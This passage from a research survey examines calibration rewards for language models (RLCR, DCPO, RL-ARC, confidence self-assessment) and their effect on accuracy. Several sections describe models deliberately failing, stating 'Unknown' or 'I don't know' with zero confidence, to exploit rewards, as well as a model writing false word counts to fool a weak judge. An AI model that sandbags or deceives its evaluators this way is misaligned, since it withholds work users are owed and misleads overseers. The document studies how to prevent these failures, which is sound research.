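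But the same division also magnifies trivial differences between failures. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a group contains seven honest attempts at a confidence of 0.05 and one "Unknown" at zero. In 70% of such groups, every attempt is wrong. Each attempt then earns −0.0025 and "Unknown" earns 0, and the division turns that difference into an advantage of +2.65 for giving up. When one attempt is right, the advantage of giving up is −0.31. Averaged over all possible groups, it is about +1.7. Without the division, the average would be −0.002, which would slightly discourage giving up, as it should.

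Even a reward that is safe in expectation can push a model to give up on very hard problems, because standard GRPO doesn't exactly maximize expected reward. This calculation covers a single problem and assumes honest confidences, whereas a real model's updates also carry over from one problem to another. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their training because it biases confidence, which is a related problem.

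The proofs also compare only calibrated predictions, and most models start out overconfident. If a model states confidence c when its chance of success is p, its expected reward under k = 1 is 2pc − c², which is negative whenever c is more than twice p. For example, Ni and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 0.972. Treating those averages as a single problem gives an expected reward of −0.46. Lowering its confidence to 0.25 would raise the reward to +0.06, while failing on purpose and stating zero confidence would raise it to 0. Trying to succeed and stating calibrated confidence still earns the most, but a model that happens to give up early in training would gain almost as much.

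### When training produces deliberate failure

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a small open-weight model. For each problem, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and received a single reward for the whole output. They trained a separate copy of the model with each reward for 500 steps, then sampled 16 responses to every test question.

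They sorted the mathematics problems in two of their datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, into thirds by difficulty. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten short sources, two of which are relevant. To make HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two sources from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant sources, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both, so the model has to answer from memory.

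The table shows the percentage of right answers after training. Sets of three figures are for easy, medium and hard questions. The "Brier-log hybrid" gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and meets all three conditions for a safe reward.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
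| Pure log loss | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Pure Brier | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Log-1 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Brier-2 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 95.1 / 74.6 / 31.7 | 33.1 / 22.6 / 29.2 | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

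The zeros are rounded from accuracies of at most 0.04%. Training with the pure calibration rewards left the model almost unable to answer correctly on any dataset, including easy mathematics problems it would otherwise have solved 95% of the time.

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with Brier-2 got 16% fewer easy questions right, 45% fewer medium ones and 54% fewer hard ones. This roughly fits the algebra, because the model has an incentive to give up only on questions it would probably get wrong. By the end of training, some outputs were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

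The other datasets fit the theory less well. Brier-2 barely reduced accuracy on BigMath, even on the hardest third, where the model is right only a third of the time and the theory predicts it should fail on purpose. On DeepMath it reduced accuracy to zero, even though some of those problems must have been well above the break-even point.

A dataset's average difficulty seems to predict these results better than the difficulty of each question. With correctness-only training, the model is right about 68% of the time on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, against about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on HotpotQA-Modified. Brier-2, which breaks even at 50%, did little damage on BigMath and HotpotQA but did more on the two datasets below that point. Log-1 breaks even at about 65% and also did little damage on BigMath and HotpotQA.

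One would expect this from a model that can't yet distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. Such a model has to treat all problems alike, so it scores best by trying everything if its average success rate is above the break-even point, and by giving up on everything if not. HotpotQA-Modified may be an intermediate case because the model can sometimes detect that a source is missing. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation. If it is right, though, a developer who tests a hackable reward on fairly easy problems could conclude that it is harmless, then see the model give up on a harder set.

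Selective failure can also stay hidden. Tan and colleagues point out that a model might give up on hard questions while training improves it on the others, so its overall accuracy still rises. A KL penalty might slow this shift, but it wouldn't change which behaviour the reward function scores higher.

Log loss can work if the stated confidence has a floor. Tan and colleagues converted each whole number from 0 to 100 into a probability, with 0 becoming 1/202. They then gave log loss a weight of about 0.19, so that failing would score higher than succeeding only at a confidence below 1/203, which the model couldn't state. On all four datasets, its accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness.

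They repeated some of the tests with Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), and the results largely agreed with the theory. All three models are small, so the tests can't confirm Damani and colleagues' suspicion that larger models are more prone to this behaviour.

Rewards that are equally safe against deliberate failure can still produce different calibration. Brier-1 penalizes a miscalibrated confidence by (p − c)², so it treats overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Tan and colleagues designed families of safe rewards that penalize one more than the other. Rewards that penalized overconfidence less mostly produced more overconfident models, as expected. On BigMath, a reward close to the lenient extreme left the model almost as overconfident as correctness-only training did, while Brier-1 and the hybrid produced good calibration.

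### A safe reward that lost accuracy

The hybrid's result on DeepMath is the main exception to the theory. The hybrid gives a model no incentive to fail, but accuracy on easy problems was 33% with it, compared with 53% with correctness-only training.

A small reward gap is one possible explanation. The hybrid's gap is −ln(1 − c), or 0.51 at a confidence of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for Brier-1 and 1 for correctness-only training. Consistent with this explanation, the safe rewards with smaller gaps tended to have slightly lower accuracy on DeepMath.

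But the loss wasn't greatest where success is rarest, as it should have been if a small gap were enough to cause it. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, the model is right about a fifth of the time and the hybrid's gap is only about 0.2, yet accuracy fell by less than two points. It fell by less than one point on the hardest third of BigMath. Within DeepMath, the hybrid lost 38% of the right answers on easy problems, 43% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones, so the loss didn't consistently grow as the gap shrank there either.

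Formatting problems could also have contributed to the loss for Qwen 2.5. Tan and colleagues blame badly formatted outputs for odd calibration results with Qwen 3 (4B) on this same dataset. Unreadable outputs at test time are unlikely to explain the whole loss for Qwen 2.5, because the evaluation asked the model again for its answer when it couldn't read the first output. Formatting could still have mattered during training, where a missing or invalid confidence counted as the worst possible one. For a wrong answer, that is 0.995, which loses 4.3 points under the hybrid and 1 point under Brier-1. The output also loses at least 1.5 points of separate formatting rewards.

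A combination of the two explanations fits the results better than either alone. At a 40% chance of success, an honest attempt scores only 0.09 more than giving up under the hybrid, and 0.16 more under Brier-1. A long solution that hits the length limit before stating a confidence loses 5.8 points under the hybrid and 2.5 under Brier-1, a risk that giving up in one word avoids. Giving up therefore becomes the better policy once about 1.6% of attempts run out of room under the hybrid, or about 6% under Brier-1. DeepMath problems plausibly need longer solutions than the others, and HotpotQA answers are short, which would explain why only DeepMath results suffered. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require the share of truncated outputs during training. It does suggest that every part of the reward has to be safe, even the parts that concern only formatting.

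### Asking the model whether it knows

A model can fail on purpose even if it gives no numerical confidence and its answer and forecast are in separate outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, ask whether it knows the answer. The model can't see either response while writing the other.

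They train with an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It adds random noise to the model's weights to create many variants, scores each variant on both prompts, and moves the weights towards the variants that scored best. One score covers both the answer and the self-assessment, so the two are coupled even though their prompts are separate.

In one test, the score depended only on whether the model's self-assessment matched its result. A model can earn the full point every time by saying "No", it won't succeed, and then failing on purpose. An honest model with probability p of success earns the larger of p and 1 − p on average, so even at 90% it would score higher by failing. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

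Park and colleagues prevent this with a joint reward that adds a point for correctness:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model that says "No", meaning it doesn't know the answer, now earns 1 point whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by either failing on purpose or trying. A model with a chance of success p earns 2p points on average by saying "Yes". When p is below one half, "No" is the better response, and raising p from 10% to 40% earns nothing extra. This is the weak form of best effort, like the flat rewards that Tan and colleagues allow.

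Park and colleagues had to change the learning rate to get usable results from the alignment-only reward. The table compares the versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Discrimination measures how much more often the model says "Yes" to questions it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A score of 0 is chance, and 1 is moderate discrimination.

| Training | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0.20 |
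| Correctness only | 44.2% | 0.24 |
| Alignment only, changed learning rate | 35.7% | 0.65 |
| Joint reward | 41.9% | 0.93 |

Under the joint reward, the model kept most of its accuracy and learned to judge its knowledge better than it did under the alignment-only reward, although the learning rates differed, which makes that comparison less reliable. Its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Larger models gained accuracy under the joint reward, with Qwen2.5 3B rising from 35.7% to 51.2%. Those gains can't be attributed to self-assessment, because the reward includes a point for correctness.

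Low accuracy after such training can have other causes. In another experiment, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Accuracy on the fictional facts stayed at about 51% with the evolution strategy but fell to nearly zero with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, one of them GRPO. They attribute the drop to forgetting. Forgetting a fact and withholding it produce the same score, so someone has to read the outputs to tell them apart.

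A model can also withhold an answer because the user asked it to. When Park and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" where appropriate, the jointly trained 3B model's accuracy dropped from 51.2% to 40.9%, because the grader counts abstentions as wrong. The untrained model's accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%. But the trained model's decisions to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

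Tan and colleagues describe how to build a reward that favours abstaining when the model's confidence c is below a chosen threshold t. They subtract one constant from the reward for right answers and another from the reward for wrong ones, so that the gap between the two rewards changes sign at t. For RLCR's reward, the gap becomes 2(c − t).

The same distinction applies here as with Brier-2. An honest attempt with chance of success c earns (c − t)² on average, and a sure failure with zero confidence earns t², so the model scores better by giving up when c is below 2t. A developer who wants a model to abstain when its chance of success is below 20% should therefore set t to 10%.

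## Does rewarding calibration cost accuracy?

RLCR's reward gives an honest model no incentive to fail on purpose, but the model could still become less accurate for other reasons, and experimental results conflict. Damani and colleagues, who developed RLCR, found almost no loss of accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which proposes the rival method DCPO, reports that a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training.

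### The original experiments

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, the dataset with missing sources. They trained a second copy with a reward for correctness alone. On 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the RLCR model got 62.1% right and the correctness-only model got 63.0%. The ECE was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the correctness-only model.

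Each accuracy figure has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so the difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. The test was also too small to rule out a real loss of two or three points. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, since the correctness-only model's score fell to 62.3% when the prompt also asked it to analyse its uncertainty.

The mathematics results were similar. After training on 15,000 Big-Math problems, RLCR averaged 72.7% accuracy on three test sets with an ECE of 0.10, while correctness-only training averaged 72.9% with an ECE of 0.26. In reruns of the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR lost 0.4 points of accuracy on OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 points on Qwen3-8B.

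One variant did lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR's uncertainty analyses in mathematics tended to be generic, so before RLCR training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each with an analysis written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up improved calibration and barely changed accuracy in mathematics (72.2%). But on five other kinds of test, average accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for correctness-only training.

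Most of this loss, which at first looked like forgetting, came from how the model formatted its answers. Damani and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

Damani and colleagues also replaced the Brier penalty with log loss, which can reward a model for failing deliberately. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, it still got 59.5% right and showed no sign of deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues' 3B model, trained with a similar reward on the same kind of data, got only 20% of the easy questions right. Damani and colleagues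 suspect that the outcome depends on both data and model size, but here accuracy collapsed in the smaller model.

A developer can also preserve the solver's accuracy by leaving it unchanged and training a second model to judge its answers. A 7B classifier trained this way had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On Big-Math and the other mathematics tests, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58, and it needs only one model.

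### How DCPO separates the two rewards

DCPO keeps the answer and the confidence in one output but trains them on different signals:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The program samples eight such outputs for each problem.
2. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each confidence gets a target halfway between that answer's own result and the group's success rate. If two of the eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for the right ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones.
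4. The reward for the confidence is minus its distance from the target. A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer therefore gets −0.775. Badly formatted outputs get a penalty of 1.
5. The program calculates one set of advantages from the answer rewards and another from the confidence rewards.
6. A mask applies the first set only to the tokens up to the answer and the second only to the confidence tokens.

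A wrong answer with a badly judged confidence therefore receives no extra penalty on its reasoning, as it would under RLCR.

The target uses the group's success rate because a single result is a noisy measure of how hard a problem is. It also uses the individual result so that the model can learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With the group rate alone, accuracy averaged 60.5% across five mathematics tests, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.209. With individual results alone, accuracy was 58.7% and ECE was 0.138. An equal mix of the two gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128.

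The distance in step 4 is not a proper scoring rule when the target is a mixture. Suppose a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones and is right 60% of the time. The target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the model minimizes its expected loss by always forecasting 0.8. Squaring the distance would fix this. Wang and colleagues use the same mixture for supervised training and prove that, under any strictly proper score, the best single forecast for a question is still the model's true success rate on that question.

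### The cost that DCPO is meant to avoid

DCPO's developers compared the methods by training Qwen3-8B with each one on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset. They tested the correctness-only model twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that also asked for its confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Correctness only, ordinary prompt | Correctness only, asked for confidence | RLCR |
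|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Average | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 |

Asking the correctness-only model for its confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. When both models get this confidence prompt, RLCR is 0.9 points less accurate on average but ahead on three of the five tests. RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than the correctness-only model with the ordinary prompt. This second comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to train for calibration at all, because a model that only solves problems doesn't need the confidence prompt.

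The loss under the confidence prompt comes entirely from the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. Each model attempted every problem four times. If all 120 attempts at AIME 2024 were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about six points, so a 7.2-point gap is weak evidence by itself.

Other results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* make a real loss more plausible. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with correctness-only training. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, RLCR scored lower in all ten mathematics comparisons. The clearest difference was on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where Llama got 28.8% right with RLCR and 36.3% with correctness-only training, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. If those correctness-only scores come from the ordinary prompt, though, the prompt may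 explain part of the difference.

Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO also has to state a confidence, yet it averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five tests. Removing the separation between the two rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the ECE to 0.258. This is the best evidence that coupling the rewards causes the loss of accuracy, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

The size of the effect is less certain. Accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1% depending on the mixture in the confidence target, even though the mask stops that target from directly training the answer tokens. Either the change affected the answers through the shared weights, or training runs differ by a couple of points by chance. If runs do vary that much, a single pair can't measure a 3.5-point loss precisely.

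### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* explains the loss of accuracy with a proof that, in an overconfident model, the gradient for accuracy conflicts with the gradient for calibration. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along either one makes the other quantity worse.

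For a given question, let r be the model's accuracy, c its average confidence, and R the result of a single output (1 or 0). The proof assumes that c is greater than r and that right outputs tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A step towards higher accuracy makes right outputs more likely, which also raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be calibrated. With squared loss, the inner product is

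−2(c − r) Cov(R, confidence)

which is negative under those assumptions.

However, the calibration loss in the proof is the distance between c and r, and a step towards higher accuracy also raises r. The appendix differentiates the loss only through c, which in effect holds r fixed while accuracy improves. It justifies this with an "Assumption 3", but the proposition lists only two assumptions.

The paper doesn't give the version in which the target moves, but it is easy to derive. The gradient of −(c − r)² is −2(c − r) times the gradient of c minus the gradient of r. Its inner product with the accuracy gradient is

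2(c − r)(Var R − Cov(R, confidence))

The covariance equals Var R multiplied by the difference between average confidence in right answers and average confidence in wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed Var R. The product is therefore never negative for an overconfident model, so the result has the opposite sign to the paper's. Both calculations assume that the policy can change the probability of each output separately.

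For example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, for an overall average of 0.89. The inner product is −0.024 if the target is held fixed, but +0.21 if the target is free to move. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by getting more answers right, a possibility the original proof leaves out.

RLCR's actual reward compares each confidence with a single result rather than comparing two averages, but the conclusion is similar. At a stated confidence of c, the Brier part of the reward is 2c − 1 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. For a model that always states 0.97, this adds 0.94 to the one point it gets for being right. Early in training, when most models are very overconfident, the calibration term therefore strengthens the incentive to be right.

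The two parts of the reward conflict when confidence is below one half, which is why RLCR's reward gap is small on hard problems. But this conflict arises only after the model has learned to state low confidence on those problems, not in the overconfident state that the proof describes.

The proof does apply if something outside the update fixes the target, as in DCPO's confidence reward, where the program first calculates the group's success rate and then treats it as a number to match. The proof doesn't explain a loss under RLCR, where the answer tokens also get credit for changing the result. The ablation is still evidence that coupling reduces accuracy, but the cause must be something else, such as a weaker or noisier training signal.

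### RL-ARC

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested RLCR against correctness-only training again and proposed another repair. Their method keeps a coupled reward but has the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. It starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts a further penalty:

- for a right answer, 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences
- for a wrong answer, 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning

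A model therefore earns the most reward when it is right and confident in both its reasoning and its answer. The extra penalties make the reward slightly improper, so a model with a 50% chance of success does best by reporting about 0.47 confidence in its answer. It still has no incentive to fail deliberately, because its expected reward rises with its chance of success.

The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests after training on Big-Math.

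| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

Average accuracy here is 0.6 to 7.4 points lower after RLCR than after correctness-only training, but these averages give a competition with 30 or 40 problems the same weight as a test with more than a thousand. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the Llama model solved 70% after correctness-only training and 45% after RLCR. That difference of ten problems accounts for five of the 7.4 points. On the larger tests, RLCR lowered accuracy by three points on Big-Math, one on GSM8K and five on MATH-500.

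Qwen3-8B is also the model that showed the large AIME loss in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. But in Lee and Lee's experiment, it solved 43% of AIME 2024 with correctness-only training and 40% with RLCR, a difference of one problem. With RLCR, it did equally well on AIME 2025 and three points better on MATH-500.

RL-ARC's advantage is uncertain for the same reason. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC scored six points lower than correctness-only training on MATH-500, but it solved one more problem on AIME 2024, which offset part of that loss in the average. When Lee and Lee varied the strengths of the two penalties, accuracy in mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no steady trend. This 3.5-point range is wider than the two-point loss they report for RLCR on the same model.

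### Comparing the experiments

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also argues that earlier methods generally fail to balance accuracy with calibration. The next table compares the papers' in-domain results for RLCR. The first column gives the method each paper proposes. The averages for DCPO's other two models and for code come from its separate test scores.

| Paper's own method | Model | Task | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference |
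|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | −0.9 |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | −0.2 |
| RLCR | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | −0.4 |
| RLCR | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | −0.9 |
| DCPO | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 | −3.9 |
| DCPO | Qwen3-14B | mathematics | 64.3 | 59.8 | −4.5 |
| DCPO | Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 14.1 | 10.6 | −3.5 |
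| DCPO | Qwen3-8B | code | 51.4 | 48.2 | −3.2 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | −2.0 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 | −0.6 |
| RL-ARC | Llama-8B, distilled | mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | −7.4 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3 | 54.7 | −1.6 |

RLCR is behind in all twelve rows, by a median of 1.8 points. Many of the differences are within the noise, and the rows aren't twelve independent tests because they share models and test questions. But if RLCR didn't reduce accuracy, it would probably be ahead in some rows, so a small loss seems more likely than none.

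None of the three papers reports repeated training runs. Damani and colleagues give intervals, but these cover only the choice of test questions. DCPO's evaluation averages over repeated samples from one trained model. Neither measures how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. The smallest losses come from the paper that proposes RLCR and the largest from papers that propose a replacement, which may be because researchers usually know best how to tune their own method.

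The results differ outside the training domain, where RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training in five of the eight comparisons made by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee. With Qwen3-8B, for instance, Lee and Lee found that correctness-only training on mathematics lowered average accuracy on other tasks from 51.4% to 47.2%, while RLCR lowered it only to 51.0%.

In six of those eight comparisons, and in all twelve in the table, RLCR changes the starting model's accuracy in the same direction as correctness-only training does, but by less. One would expect this if RLCR simply moved the policy a shorter distance in the same number of steps, in which case the loss of accuracy might shrink with longer training. The papers compare the methods after a fixed amount of training, so their results can't show whether RLCR learns more slowly or has a lower maximum accuracy.

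RLCR could learn more slowly in experiments that divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as standard GRPO does. This division can magnify the small advantage of giving up, and it also magnifies small differences in confidence. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, seven with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.8. Correctness-only training would give them all an advantage of zero. RLCR with the division gives the less confident answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get, so the update reinforces the whole output, including its wrong reasoning.

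Such groups are common. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, 61% of the responses belonged to questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem and left out the division. Without the division, the output in the example would get only +0.15, while a lone right answer at a confidence of 0.9 would get +1.58. Tan and colleagues also left out the division, and their accuracy losses with the same reward were about two points or less.

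Both DCPO's developers and Lee and Lee used groups of eight and describe their algorithm as GRPO. If their RLCR runs kept the division, it could explain part of the larger loss. It would also explain why DCPO avoids the loss, since DCPO's mask keeps differences in confidence away from the reasoning. But Lee and Lee's small loss with Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this explanation well. Retraining RLCR with and without the division on the same data would test it directly.

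The benefit RLCR brings in return for any lost accuracy also varies. Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B learned to use the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve, so its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

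They trace this to the narrow range of confidences the model wrote throughout training. Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on a balanced range of confidences before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning uses the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Across five methods, including RLCR and DCPO, CalibSFT improved calibration while accuracy stayed similar.

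### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI has applied separate rewards to a broader kind of self-report. In December 2025 it published a method that trains a model to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. If the model cheats on the task and admits it, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

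This removes the incentive to hide a bad answer but doesn't make the answer better. In one experiment, a model was trained to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and its answers were judged by a weaker model that couldn't count well. The trained model learned to write a false word count after each sentence, and the judge became worse at catching violations in the main answers. Over the same period, the confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same weak model judged them.

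Rewarding confessions separately from answers matters for much the same reason as it does with stated confidence. Barak and colleagues note that blatant, deliberate misbehaviour should be easier to confess convincingly, and that honest confessions are less likely when the model failed because it was confused. If the honesty reward were also used to train the answer, it could favour blatant violations over honest mistakes, just as a badly designed calibration reward favours an attempt that is sure to fail over one that might succeed.

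Barak and colleagues compare confessions before and after training and find that the trained model more often admits that its misbehaviour broke a specific requirement. They don't compare task performance, so their results don't show whether learning to confess improved or worsened the main answers.

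## Does learning to predict success alter the policy through shared weights?

If the solver's reward doesn't depend on the forecast, training doesn't reward the solver for being predictable. DCPO keeps the two separate with a mask, and other methods put the forecast under a separate prompt. When neither task takes the other's output as input, only the shared weights connect them. An update that improves the forecasts still changes the solver as a side effect, and the reward doesn't determine whether that change helps or harms.

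### How one update affects two tasks

Let s be the gradient of the solving score and f the gradient of the forecasting score. A small step of size η along f changes the solving score by about

η |s| |f| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. Forecast training improves solving (positive transfer) if the angle is below 90 degrees and harms it (interference) if the angle is above 90 degrees. In the second case the gradients conflict, which is the problem that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, set out to solve.

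If a model has only two weights and its solving gradient is s = (3, 1), the solving score rises three times as fast with the first weight as with the second. A step of 0.01 times s raises the solving score by 0.10. A model trained on both tasks normally steps along the sum of the two gradients. The table shows how such a step changes the solving score for four possible forecasting gradients.

| Forecasting gradient f | Angle between f and s | Change in solving score, plain sum | Change in solving score, gradient surgery |
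|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 45° | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| (−1, 2) | 98° | +0.09 | +0.098 |
| (−10, 20) | 98° | 0 | +0.098 |
| (−20, 40) | 98° | −0.10 | +0.098 |

The three conflicting forecasting gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The shortest one slows the solver's improvement but doesn't reverse it. At this angle, a forecasting gradient makes the solver worse only if it is more than about seven times as long as the solving gradient.

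Yu and colleagues likewise argue that conflict between gradients does little damage by itself. They expect serious harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the scores curve sharply. A training step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients.

Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that points against the other. If f and s conflict, it replaces f with

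f − (f · s / |s|²) s

which is at right angles to s. It treats s in the same way and leaves gradients alone if they don't conflict. For f = (−20, 40), this turns a loss of 0.10 on solving into a gain of 0.098 and costs the forecaster about 1% of its progress. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches in multi-task reinforcement learning.

Later work disputes the need for such methods. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with the plain sum of the losses, on image tasks and a reinforcement learning benchmark. None of them consistently beat the plain sum once it had the usual protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the special methods help mainly by reducing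 overfitting. They also describe a concurrent study by Xin and colleagues, which found that tuning the weight on each loss works as well as the special methods. If forecast training harms a solver, a developer might first try giving the forecasting loss less weight.

The angle between s and f describes only one step. Once the solver has reached a peak on its training problems, s is zero, and a small step along f can't improve the solving score there. Any lasting benefit must come from something else, such as internal features that the model learns by forecasting and can use to solve new problems.

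Researchers have added prediction tasks to reinforcement learning to change the policy through shared weights since at least 2016, such as predicting changes in pixels or the depth of a scene. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these tasks help most when the target matters for solving the main task and isn't directly available in the agent's current observations. A model's pass rate meets the second condition, since it isn't given in the problem statement. It is less clear that it meets the first, because predicting that a problem is hard doesn't provide a way to solve it.

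### Value functions

Researchers encountered this problem in video games before they encountered it in language models. A game-playing agent often learns a policy (the "actor") together with a value function (the "critic"), which predicts the total reward the agent will still collect. The training program uses these predictions to judge which actions turned out better than expected. If the only reward is one point for a right answer at the end, the value at the start is the chance of success, so a value function is an early form of self-prediction.

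Agents that learn from images usually compute both the policy and the value from one network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sharing the network saves computation and can improve its features, but if the value loss dominates, those features may suit predicting value better than choosing actions.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, studied this at OpenAI on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Their baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. When they gave PPO separate policy and value networks, it did far worse than with a shared one, so the value forecasts were evidently building features that the policy needed. But sharing also let each task disturb the other. Their algorithm tries to keep the benefit without the disturbance:

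1. For 32 rounds, a policy network trains on the game's reward while a separate value network learns to forecast that reward.
2. The program records the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in the situations it has met.
3. In an auxiliary phase, an extra output on the policy network learns to forecast the value, in six passes over the stored data. A KL term penalizes changes from the recorded action probabilities.
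4. The next 32 rounds begin with the updated policy network.

The extra output exists only to shape the features. Neither the agent nor the training program uses its forecasts.

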